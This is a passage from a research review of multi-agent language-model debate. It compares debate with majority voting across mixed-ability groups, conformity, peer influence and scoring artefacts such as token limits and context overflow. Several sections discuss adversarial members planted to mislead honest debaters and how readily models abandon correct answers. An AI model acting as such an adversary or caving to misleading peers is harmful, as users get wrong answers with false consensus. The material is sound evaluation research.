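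Chatroom members answer privately at the start, but their later prompts omit that answer, whereas prompts in a standard debate include it. Ni and Zou's experiments with scripted peers showed that hiding a model's own first answer can make it far more likely to give in to its peers.

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of a debate that differed only in the first round. GPT-3.5-Turbo members resisted an adversary better when they first answered independently than when they spoke in turn from the start. The actual difference may be larger, because the score leaves out any member whose first answer matches the adversary's. An adversary also did less harm when it joined after the honest members had agreed, although by then each member had other members agreeing with it as well as an answer of its own.

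Commitment can't be the whole explanation, since Ko and colleagues' deciding member had not answered before and still resisted a single adversary. But it had read messages from four honest peers, each of which stated an answer. Chatroom members can discuss a question for many rounds without answering it, so an adversary that writes a tenth of the messages may supply a much larger share of the stated answers. This would also explain why eight more honest members gave so little protection.

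To test this explanation, experimenters could have every chatroom member post its own answer before the adversary first speaks, and keep those answers visible in the prompts throughout. If the damage from one adversary then fell to the level in standard debates, the missing first answers would be the main cause. If the damage stayed high, testing mathematics problems in the same chatroom could show how much depends on the type of question.

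## Honest members that differ in model, ability or readiness to agree

Honest models make mistakes, so a group can mislead its members even without an adversary. The usual argument for mixed groups is that members running on different models should miss different questions, so one can correct another.

The argument is hard to test because a model that differs from its peers usually differs in ability too, as the newcomers did in Nilayam and colleagues' experiments. It may also differ in how readily it gives in to its peers. A gain from mixing models could therefore come from a stronger member, from errors that overlap less, or from members that keep their correct answers.

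### A weaker or stronger third member

Wynn and colleagues built ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. They drew questions from MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For each group, they compared the vote on the round 0 answers with the vote after two revisions, averaging over five random samples of 100 questions.

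Three of the groups contain the same two Llama members and differ only in the third slot:

| Third member | CommonsenseQA, first → final vote (%) | MMLU, first → final vote (%) | GSM8K, first → final vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (weaker) | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (stronger) | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

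With a third Llama, the group's accuracy falls by about 4 points during the debate. With a Mistral instead, it falls by 7 to 8 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it falls by 1.8 points on CommonsenseQA but rises by 3.0 and 4.4 points on the other two tests. The standard errors of these accuracies are about 1 to 4 points, so no single difference is very reliable, but the three groups rank in the same order on all three tests.

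The vote includes the Mistral's own answer, so some of the loss may come from the Mistral revising badly rather than from its effect on the Llamas. Three Mistrals debating each other lost 9.2 points on MMLU.

Two GPT-4o-mini members were less affected by a weak third member. When the third was a Mistral, the group lost 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA, 2.0 on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K, while three GPT-4o-mini members stayed within a point of their first vote. Wynn and colleagues conclude that debate can reduce accuracy even when strong members outnumber weak ones. The losses in the group with two GPT-4o-mini members are too small to establish this, but the two Llamas also outnumbered a weaker Mistral, and that group lost more.

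When GPT-4o-mini debated with two Mistrals, accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.8% to 58.8%. When it debated with one Mistral and one Llama, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Two copies of a weak model may make the same mistake, and so form a wrong majority, more often than a Llama and a Mistral would. But the Llama is also the better model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of ability either.

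### Eighty groups from three tiers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* varied ability much more systematically. The full study covers 23 open models, of which 19 were available in time for the mixed groups. The researchers sorted these into strong, middle and weak tiers by their accuracy when answering alone. They built 80 groups of three, covering all ten combinations of tiers. No group contains two models of the same generation from the same developer.

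Each group debated 100 questions from each of four sets: arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Every member answered once in round 0 and twice after reading the others' answers, so each group gave nine answers per question.

The control is a roster-matched vote, a majority vote over independent answers from the same models in the same proportions as in the debate. Each of the three models answers the question three times, giving nine votes. The debate produces the same number of answers, so the difference in results should mostly reflect the exchange of answers.

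The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a difference of −1.04 points (95% interval −1.61 to −0.52). A second set of questions gave nearly the same difference (−0.93). The debates scored lower than the votes on arithmetic, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and tied with them on MMLU.

The gap is small, and in many of the 320 comparisons there was none. The debate did better in 83 of them, and the median difference was exactly zero. The members' sampling temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 in the debates but were always 1.0 in the votes. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because varying the temperatures in votes among copies of one model changed accuracy by at most 0.41 points.

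The results by tier are more informative:

| Members | Debate (%) | Roster-matched vote (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.44* |
| 2 strong, 1 middle | 92.5 | 92.8 | −0.28 |
| 2 strong, 1 weak | 91.7 | 92.2 | −0.59 |
| 1 strong, 1 middle, 1 weak | 90.6 | 90.9 | −0.31 |
| 1 strong, 2 middle | 90.3 | 91.5 | −1.22 |
| 1 strong, 2 weak | 87.4 | 89.3 | −1.91 |
| 3 middle | 87.0 | 88.2 | −1.16* |
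| 2 middle, 1 weak | 84.9 | 87.1 | −2.19* |
| 1 middle, 2 weak | 80.8 | 83.7 | −2.87* |
| 3 weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.13 |

An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% interval excludes zero. The rows average about a point below the overall accuracies, but the gap between debate and vote is almost the same.

Replacing one member of an all-weak group with a strong one raises the debate's accuracy by 11.8 points, from 75.6% to 87.4%. It raises the vote's accuracy by 12.6 points, so the group gets the full benefit of the strong member without any debate. Replacing one member of an all-strong group with a weak one has a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 2.0 points in the debate and 1.0 in the vote.

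The honest bonus that Nilayam and colleagues measured is how much the original members improved after reading the newcomer's answers, which they could not have done without a debate. But a user who only wants the group's answer might have done just as well by letting the newcomer vote several times.

The researchers conclude that accuracy follows the members' ability rather than their diversity. The table clearly supports the claim about ability, but it can't settle the one about diversity because all 80 groups contain three different models. Testing diversity would require comparing, say, three different middle models with three copies of one equally accurate middle model.

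### Two members against one

The study also includes 15 pairs of models, each arranged in two ways. The stronger model fills two of the three slots in one arrangement (AAB), and the weaker model fills two in the other (ABB). The two arrangements therefore differ only in which model fills one slot.

| Group | Debate (%) | Roster-matched vote (%) | Difference, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
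| Two stronger, one weaker | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 (−5.33 to −0.65) |
| One stronger, two weaker | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 (−4.62 to +1.02) |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.41) |

If debate let a stronger minority persuade a weaker majority, it should lose fewer points than a vote when the weaker model takes the second slot. The debate loses 3.2 points in that swap and the vote loses 4.3. The difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals are too wide for a one-point difference to be good evidence of this effect.

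The last two rows cover 20 sets of four models debating in groups of five, with 15 answers in each vote. In these groups, debate does about as well as voting. The only significant advantage for debate in any of these larger groups or pairs was 2.8 points on MMLU, in groups that included the weakest model twice. The researchers made 20 such comparisons by task across all their mixed groups, so one positive result could be due to chance.

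When the researchers weighted each model's votes by its accuracy alone, voting's lead over the three-model debates grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The lead was also 1.35 points when they applied the same weights to new questions, so the weights weren't just fitted to the first set.

### Overturning wrong majorities and still losing

The transcripts from the same study seem to be evidence in favor of debate. Mixed groups overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for uniform groups. Across the study, members switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 7.6% of all member–question pairs, and from right to wrong in 4.0%.

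This is compatible with losing to the vote, because the overturning rate leaves out two things. It doesn't count right majorities that the debate spoils, and it compares the group with its own three first answers rather than with nine independent ones. An invented case with 100 questions shows how this works:

| Step | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Vote over the three round 0 answers | 84 |
| Debate corrects 10 of the 16 wrong answers | +10 |
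| Debate spoils 6 of the 84 right answers | −6 |
| Final vote of the debate | 88 |
| Vote over nine independent answers | 89 |

The debate overturns 62.5% of the wrong majorities and raises the score by four questions, but six more independent answers would have raised it by five.

When the researchers varied the number of rounds in ten of the mixed groups, nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Accuracy was 84.6% for the vote over the first answers, 87.2% after one revision, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two, three or four. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.0% and then fell to 78.6% by the last round.

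Mixed groups overturn more wrong majorities partly because the third member is more likely to have the right answer when the other two are wrong. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so when two are wrong, the third often is too. The third member of a mixed group may also be stronger than the other two, which can't happen in a uniform group. And two weak models can form a wrong majority on a fairly easy question, where the right answer is easier to recognize. The 63.7% and 42.9% therefore reflect ability and question difficulty as well as diversity.

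Voting also benefits when members' mistakes overlap less, since wrong answers from different models tend to be scattered while right answers coincide. The study found 19 cases in which a weak or middle group's debate beat its best member's single answer by at least 10 points. In these cases, the debates gained 13.5 points on average and the matching votes gained 16.4. The votes gained more even though the researchers had picked the cases by the debate's success, which should favor debate.

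### Better than what?

Other studies of mixed groups reach more favorable conclusions, partly because they use other baselines. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two diverse members can match or beat sixteen identical ones. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared mixed groups with the worst and the best uniform group and found little benefit from mixing. The table gives the scores for standard or similar debates:

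| Work | Mixed group | Score (%) | Baseline | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Two members with different models and personas | 67.9 | Average of uniform groups of 16, one for each of three models | 65.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Three members from a pool of different models | 72.9 | Worst uniform group | 63.6 |
| | | | Best uniform group | 72.9 |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | Three members with different models | 88.4 | Vote over nine answers from the same models | 89.4 |

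If a mixed group beats the average uniform group, mixing is better than picking one of the models at random. If it beats the best uniform group, mixing is better than picking the best model. If it beats the roster-matched vote, the models gain something from reading one another.

Li and colleagues' results show how much this matters. In their main results for standard debate on three text-only test sets, uniform groups average 63.9% with Llama-3.1-8B, 69.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.2% with InternLM3-8B. The mixed group averages 72.9%, more than four points above the uniform groups' mean of 68.6%. By Yang and colleagues' standard, mixing clearly succeeded.

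It also equals the published score of the best uniform group, 72.9%. That baseline may be too demanding, because it is an average that takes the best of the three models separately for each test set. No single model reaches 72.9% in the main results.

Li and colleagues compared mixed groups with groups that used a single model in six settings, covering three forms of debate on text-only questions and on questions with images. The mixed group always beat the worst single-model group, but it beat the best one only once. Mixing models therefore seems to be a useful safeguard for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but much less useful for someone who does.

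Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more from diversity. They treat each independent line of reasoning as a channel. If every new channel has a chance α of supplying missing evidence, the expected share of uncertainty about the answer that remains after K channels is at most

(1 − α)ᴷ

With α = 0.3, this is 49% after two channels and 24% after four. Sixteen copies that reason in nearly the same way may add up to little more than one channel, so adding copies soon stops helping.

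Their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven test sets. They varied the models, the personas (short role descriptions such as "expert mathematician") or both:

| What varies within the group | Best score by vote (%) | Best score by debate (%) | Members needed to match 16 identical ones in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 | 65.5 | 16 |
| Personas | 66.0 | 66.1 | 12 |
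| Models | 71.5 | 71.3 | 4 |
| Models and personas | 76.9 | 77.4 | 2 |

Two members achieve this result only if they differ in both respects, and it takes four if they differ only in model. Two members also can't cover all three models, so their average ability may differ from that of the baseline, which includes the weak Mistral groups.

The two columns of scores in this table are strikingly close. Diversity raises the best vote score by 11.4 points and the best debate score by 11.9. Yang and colleagues' argument would hold even if the members didn't read one another's answers, and in their data most of the benefit seems to come without that exchange. Their results agree with those of *Beyond Symmetric Agents* on this point, although the two papers seem to take opposite sides on diversity.

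### Different personas on one model

Personas can make members differ without the differences in ability that come with using different models, because the same model can fill every slot. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* created 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and gave each member of a three-member group a different one. For every model, it arranged 11 groups in order from the most similar personas to the most different, and compared each with the same model debating without personas.

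The score used to rank the groups was D = det(S), where S is the matrix of similarities between the model's own representations of the three persona descriptions. D is close to 0 if the descriptions are nearly the same and rises toward 1 as they become unrelated.

The most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. As the personas became more different, accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly, by 2.9 points on MMLU. The researchers conclude that playing any role, rather than differences between the roles, lowers these models' accuracy.

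The ladder provides less evidence about whether diverse answers help, because moving up it changed the members' instructions but not how often their first answers disagreed.

Yang and colleagues found that personas made little difference to groups running on one model and added 5 to 6 points to the best score of mixed groups. Their personas were more ordinary and closer to the task, which may be why they did no such harm.

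They also show that varied text is a poor sign of useful diversity. They estimate the number of channels from how similar the members' responses are:

K* = 2ᴴ, with H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between responses, scaled to add up to 1. K* is 1 if all responses are alike and equals the number of responses if they are unrelated. On ARC, a set of school science questions, varying the personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but moved the vote's accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Varying the models raised K* less, to 1.25, but accuracy reached 83.8%.

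### How readily members agree

Models also differ in how readily they adopt their peers' answers, and ability does not fully explain the difference. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured this readiness in uniform groups of ten on difficult MMLU subjects and on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers. Each member read the answers of all nine peers before revising its own.

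| Model | Test | Adopts the most common peer answer (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 73.4 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| | Hard MMLU | 85.5 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 58.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| | Hard MMLU | 70.2 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 26.5 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| | Hard MMLU | 80.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 |

On both tests, Qwen members agreed with their peers more often than Llama members, but they gave up fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones. One likely reason is that their peers were also Qwens, which are better at these questions, so the most common answer was more often right. The same readiness to agree could reduce accuracy in a group with weaker members, so a model's behavior in a uniform group may not reliably predict its behavior in a mixed one.

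Ministral's figures on GSM-Hard call for particular caution because the researchers limited responses on that test to 350 tokens. On MMLU, Ministral often ran out of space under the same limit, and raising it to 1,024 tokens increased the rate at which it adopted the most common answer from 19.5% to 80.5%. The limit may also explain its apparent independence on GSM-Hard and some of its lost answers.

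A larger model was no more independent. In a preliminary test, Qwen2.5-32B members adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time. A few peers were also enough to produce agreement. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B members that read responses from only two peers still adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time.

To isolate the effect of readiness to agree, an experimenter has to change it without changing the model. Wynn and colleagues tried this by telling members in the prompt that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximize the total. Members did not give up right answers noticeably less often, and in many cases they did so more often. The prompt may simply have failed to make them less agreeable, since it rewarded being right but didn't ask them to resist their peers. Du and colleagues had more success with prompts that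 made members stubborn.

Telling a member to disagree is a stronger intervention. Li and colleagues tested a form of debate in which one member must challenge the other, and compared it with the standard procedure:

| Model in all slots | Standard debate (%) | Debate with an assigned challenger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | 61.3 | 57.1 |
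| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 60.1 |

The figures are averages over seven text-only test sets. The challenger's group did worse with every model, but it also had two members instead of three and debated for a different number of rounds, so the drop can't be attributed to disagreement alone. Still, the drop suggests that forced dissent isn't an easy cure for conformity.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied excessive agreement directly and, according to Wynn and colleagues, found that members disagreed less as the debate went on and that this correlated with falling accuracy. This correlation is hard to interpret because members also stop disagreeing when they all find the right answer. A cleaner test would use the same model for every member, vary the number of members told to keep their answers unless they find a specific error,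 from none to all, and score only the members whose instructions stay the same.

Members may also respond to who they think a peer is, but model labels are unlikely to explain much of the difference between mixed and uniform groups. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, the labels hardly mattered once the targets reasoned before answering.

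## Other causes of a difference between groups

Members sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to who else is in the group, such as being asked a second time. Scoring scripts can misread answers, and may do so more often in one group than in another. A difference may also look too large to be chance because a few hundred questions were each counted several times.

### Changes that need no peers

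*Not All Flips Are Conformity* provides the most detailed evidence that models change their answers even without seeing their peers' responses. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 copy–question pairs. Each copy then answered again in three separate calls, each starting from its first answer. The copies changed that answer in 36.98% of pairs when they reconsidered alone (the no-peer control), 46.85% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 50.56% when they also saw the others' reasoning.

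Without the control, an experimenter might attribute the whole 46.85% to peers. One correction is to subtract the no-peer rate, which leaves 9.87 points. Another is to keep only the 3,277 pairs in which the member stuck to its answer when alone, and count how many of them adopted a peer's answer after seeing it. That happened in 960 pairs, or 29.3%. The published totals show why the two results are so far apart:

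| | Changed after seeing peers' answers | Kept after seeing peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed alone | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Kept alone | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

Subtraction gives a net figure, (1,094 − 581) / 5,200. If peers' answers lead some members to change their answers and others to keep theirs, the two effects cancel out in this figure.

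Changes don't cancel out in the 29.3% figure, but it can include some that peers didn't cause. A member that keeps its answer in one call may change it in the next because the output varies. Suppose every member changed its answer 37% of the time, whatever it read. Subtracting the no-peer rate from the peer rate would correctly give zero. But 37% of the members that had kept their answers without peers would still change them in the peer condition, and some would land on a peer's answer by chance. The researchers judged stability from a single call, so it's unclear how many of the 960 changes happened this way. A second no-peer call for each pair would give an estimate.

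Subtraction is misleading for Qwen3-Plus. The model changed 74.07% of its answers when reconsidering alone but only 47.83% after seeing peers' answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second gives about −26 points. Yet it adopted a peer's answer in about 39% of the pairs where it had kept its own when alone. The researchers suggest that peers' answers stabilized a model that is very unstable when told to reconsider. Publishing the full two-by-two table would show both effects.

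The wording of the second request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers showed GPT-4o its earlier answer and told it either to answer again or to reconsider. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, a difference of 7.9 points (95% interval 4.4 to 11.6). A debate experiment will therefore underestimate the influence of peers if only the no-peer prompt tells members to reconsider, because that raises the control rate, and overestimate it if only the prompt with peers does.

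The control should also show each member its own earlier answer. When GPT-4o answered the same questions from scratch three times, 22.4% of answer pairs differed, which is more than the share of answers that changed under either instruction.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked for signs of peer influence within the responses themselves. They took responses in which a member had changed its answer, cut them off before the member had written any reasoning, and forced an immediate answer. The table shows how often it matched the new answer that the member went on to give:

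| Model | Changes after reading peers (%) | Changes made alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

Members tend to change their answers earlier in debate than when alone, often before they have worked through the question again. This is good evidence that peers influence some of the changes, although it can't show which ones.

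### Whether a right answer is available to copy

A group's composition also determines which answers its members can copy. In the GPT-4o experiment, 1,466 of the 3,277 pairs that were stable alone started right and 1,811 started wrong. After seeing peers' answers, 20.1% of the members that started right switched to a peer's wrong answer, and 19.3% of those that started wrong switched to a peer's right one. Members seem to have followed right and wrong peers about equally often.

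Of the 1,811 members that started wrong, 891 had no peer with the right answer, so they had no right answer to copy. Of the other 920, 37.9% switched to the right answer. These 920 also tended to have fewer peers who shared their answer than the members that started right. When the researchers weighted the two sets to have equal support from peers, members adopted right answers 33.1% of the time and wrong answers 24.4% of the time.

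When a stronger model joins a group, at least one member has the correct answer on more questions. The other models can then correct more of their mistakes without becoming any more likely to adopt a correct answer from a peer, so it helps to report corrections as a share of the models that were wrong and had a peer with the correct answer.

Counting only members that start right causes a different problem, because their answers can only get worse. This measure therefore misses corrections, as does the flip rate. The same paper tested a prompt that encouraged independence. The prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points among 294 members that had started right, had been stable alone and seemed most at risk of being misled. The researchers then chose members without using the correct answers, taking the 20% of all pairs in which a member seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Accuracy in this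 group changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0), because the prompt prevented corrections as well as errors.

### When individual gains don't reach the group

On the 1,040 contested questions, the GPT-4o members' individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after they reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning. Reconsidering alone was therefore enough for more than half of the gain.

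The rest of the gain did not improve the majority vote. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority's accuracy started at 76.22% and rose to 77.35%, whether members reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens.

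Individual accuracy can rise without changing the result of a majority vote. In a group of five, the result stays the same if the number of members with the right answer rises from three to five, or from one to two. A drop of just one, from three to two, can change it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with isolated self-correction. In both conditions, ten copies of a model answered, revised twice and voted. In self-correction, they received the same revision prompt, including their own previous answer, but no peer responses. Another control replaced the peer responses with reasoning about unrelated questions, which made the prompt longer, as in a debate, without adding relevant content.

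| Model | Test | Single answer (%) | Debate (%) | Unrelated text (%) | Self-correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard MMLU | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Hard MMLU | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
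| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard MMLU | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

On GSM-Hard, debate among Qwen instances did much better than a single answer, but slightly worse than ten Qwen instances that never communicated. Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, though the differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

The largest loss was Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where it scored 48.3% alone, 31.3% with unrelated text and 20.7% in debate. The unrelated text lowered its score by 17 points, so more than half of the 27.6-point loss in debate might have nothing to do with what the peers argued. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that this control isn't perfect, because reasoning about another question can still contain useful methods.

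The advantage of self-correction over debate also depends on sampling temperature. Raising Qwen's temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered its self-correction score on hard MMLU to 60.0%, slightly below the 61.7% it reached in debate.

### More agreement on wrong answers

Batra and colleagues also used a control without peers, which they call reflection. Three copies of a small model answered and then revised three times, either in a debate or alone. The researchers compared the debate's accuracy with that of a vote on the first answers. They also measured wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all three members ended with the same wrong answer:

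| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote (points) | Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 (interval includes zero) | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

The small accuracy gains are weak evidence that communication helps. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched for compute, but it uses only the three initial answers, while the debate produces twelve. A vote over twelve independent answers might match or beat the debate. Reflection, in which each agent revises its answers alone, also produces twelve. Debate's accuracy advantage over reflection was inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. It was larger for Llama, mainly because reflection made Llama worse.

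Wrong unanimity can rise without a loss of accuracy. If two of the three members give the same wrong answer and persuade the third, the majority vote would have been wrong anyway, but the disagreement that could have warned a user is gone. In 73–83% of groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, the final answer was the initial majority's.

To measure how much independence remains, Batra and colleagues calculate the effective number of independent voters:

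n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between members being right on the same questions. The group counts as three voters (n_eff = 3) if members are right or wrong independently of one another (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). In longer runs on questions where members had initially disagreed, n_eff was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate (ρ of about 0.90–0.97), compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection (ρ of about 0.21–0.38). After that much debate, agreement among three members is therefore hardly stronger evidence than one member's answer.

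### Faults in prompts and scoring

Replacing a group member can change parts of the prompt other than that member's answer. Batra and colleagues showed models two responses, one labeled as the model's own and the other as a peer's, and then exchanged the labels. Labeling a response as the model's own multiplied the odds of its answer relative to the other answer by about 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the same text to another position changed the odds by at most about 3%. The models also gave more weight to a peer described as having a strong track record than to one described as having a poor record. If an experimenter swaps in a stronger model and also describes it as more reliable, the description could account for part of the effect.

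Unreadable answers can distort the comparison whether the experimenter drops them or counts them as wrong. Dropping them usually inflates the accuracy of the condition that loses more answers on hard questions, since most of those answers would probably be wrong. Counting them as wrong lowers the accuracy of the condition with more unreadable answers, even if the reasoning was sound.

Nilayam and colleagues drop steps with missing answers. In the Llama setting of their matched comparison, 175 of the 1,572 possible steps are missing with the honest newcomer and 239 with the adversarial one. In the worst case, every missing step in the honest newcomer's group was a harmful change and none in the adversary's group was. Harmful changes would then make up about 24% of steps with the honest newcomer and 34% with the adversary, instead of 14.8% and 39.8%. The gap would be considerably smaller, but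 no assumption about the missing answers can reverse it.

A low token limit can greatly distort a comparison by making final answers unreadable. Under Bertalanič and Fortuna's original 350-token limit on hard MMLU, 82.2% of Ministral's final answers in debate were unreadable, compared with 30.3% in self-correction, and debate scored 26.3 points lower than self-correction. At 1,024 tokens, every Ministral answer was readable and the gap fell to 3.3 points. On GSM-Hard, at most 0.9% of answers were unreadable, so unreadable answers can't explain Ministral's much larger loss from debate on that benchmark.

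Counting unreadable answers as wrong favors debate in Batra and colleagues' data, because these answers were most common in round 0 and so lower the score of the first vote. To avoid this, the researchers use only questions on which every member gave a readable answer both in round 0 and at the end of both conditions. This removes the bias against the vote, but debate can affect which final answers are readable, and therefore which questions remain. It is better to raise the limit until nearly every answer is readable and report how many are still missing in each condition. A higher limit may not be enough for a model that keeps rechecking its work, as the Gemini adversary did.

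A script can also record an answer that a member quotes as the member's own. For example, if a member writes that a peer's answer of 12 is wrong and the correct total is 15, a script that takes the first number will record 12. This adds a harmful change that never happened if the peer is an adversary, and can add a correction that the member rejected if the peer is a strong honest newcomer. Either way, the peer seems more influential than it is. Subtracting the no-peer rate doesn't remove this error, because members that reconsider alone have no peers to quote.

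*Beyond Symmetric Agents* reduces this risk by taking the last answer stated in a response. Batra and colleagues have members put their final answer in a fixed format, which probably prevents more mistakes.

Long debates can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Seven members that each write 5,000 tokens per round produce 105,000 tokens in three rounds, over three times the capacity of a 32,000-token window. If the transcript fills the window, the model returns an empty answer, which the script counts as wrong. Independent answers rarely have this problem because their prompts don't include a transcript. The empty answers therefore make debate look worse than voting, and can make a composition look harmful just because it has more members or includes a model that writes a lot.

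This happened to five models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, all of which write long chains of reasoning. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated GSM8K or MMLU questions, at least 93% of their final answers were empty. Across 276 comparisons between uniform groups and votes over the same number of independent answers, the researchers found:

| Treatment of the affected runs | Debate minus vote (points) |
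|---|---|
| Included as first run | −1.84 |
| Left out | −0.30 |
| Repeated with a 131,000-token window | −0.06 |

Context window overflow had produced nearly all of debate's apparent disadvantage. The researchers recommend a window large enough to hold every member's response from every round, assuming each is the maximum length. Counting empty answers by round would reveal the overflow, since they become more common as the transcript grows.

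### How many independent observations there are

In Nilayam and colleagues' matched comparison, two original members answer each question in three replicates, giving six steps per question from round 0 to round 1. Copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard, and a question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. The six steps therefore provide less information than six steps on different questions would. Nilayam and colleagues publish intervals for the harmful-revision rate only in their comparison of groups that already contain an adversary. These intervals treat all steps as independent, so they may be too narrow, as may the intervals for the flip rate.

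If m observations of the same question have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. With six steps per question and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. A total of 1,400 steps then carries only as much information as 1,400 / 3.5 = 400 independent ones. The table shows how this affects the 95% interval around a rate of 40%:

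| Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent steps | Interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,400 | ±2.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 700 | ±3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 400 | ±4.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 233 | ±6.3 |

Batra and colleagues' effective number of voters follows the same logic, with three members divided by a design effect of 1 + 2ρ.

The 0.5 is only an example, since Nilayam and colleagues don't publish the correlation. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* allows a rough estimate for another task. Its 29.3% figure has an interval of 27.5% to 31.2%, which accounts for several members answering the same question. If all 3,277 pairs were independent, the interval would be about 27.7% to 30.9%. The wider interval implies a design effect of about 1.4 and a correlation of about 0.2. Replicates might be more strongly correlated, because they repeat the same question with the same model and nearly deterministic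 settings.

Resampling questions is one way to get a realistic interval. The experimenter draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If both groups answered the same questions, each draw should include both groups' answers. Variation in question difficulty then largely cancels out, so the interval for the difference between groups can be narrower than the intervals for the two separate rates would suggest.

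Bertalanič and Fortuna's statistical tests seem to treat repeated runs as separate questions, since one test counts 300 items from a set of 100 questions. For Qwen on hard MMLU, they report that self-correction beat debate by 6.0 points, with a p-value below 0.001. But debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, while self-correction scored 68%, 64% and 68%. Debate was one point ahead in the second run, and much of the average difference comes from its low score in the third. The difference may be real, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

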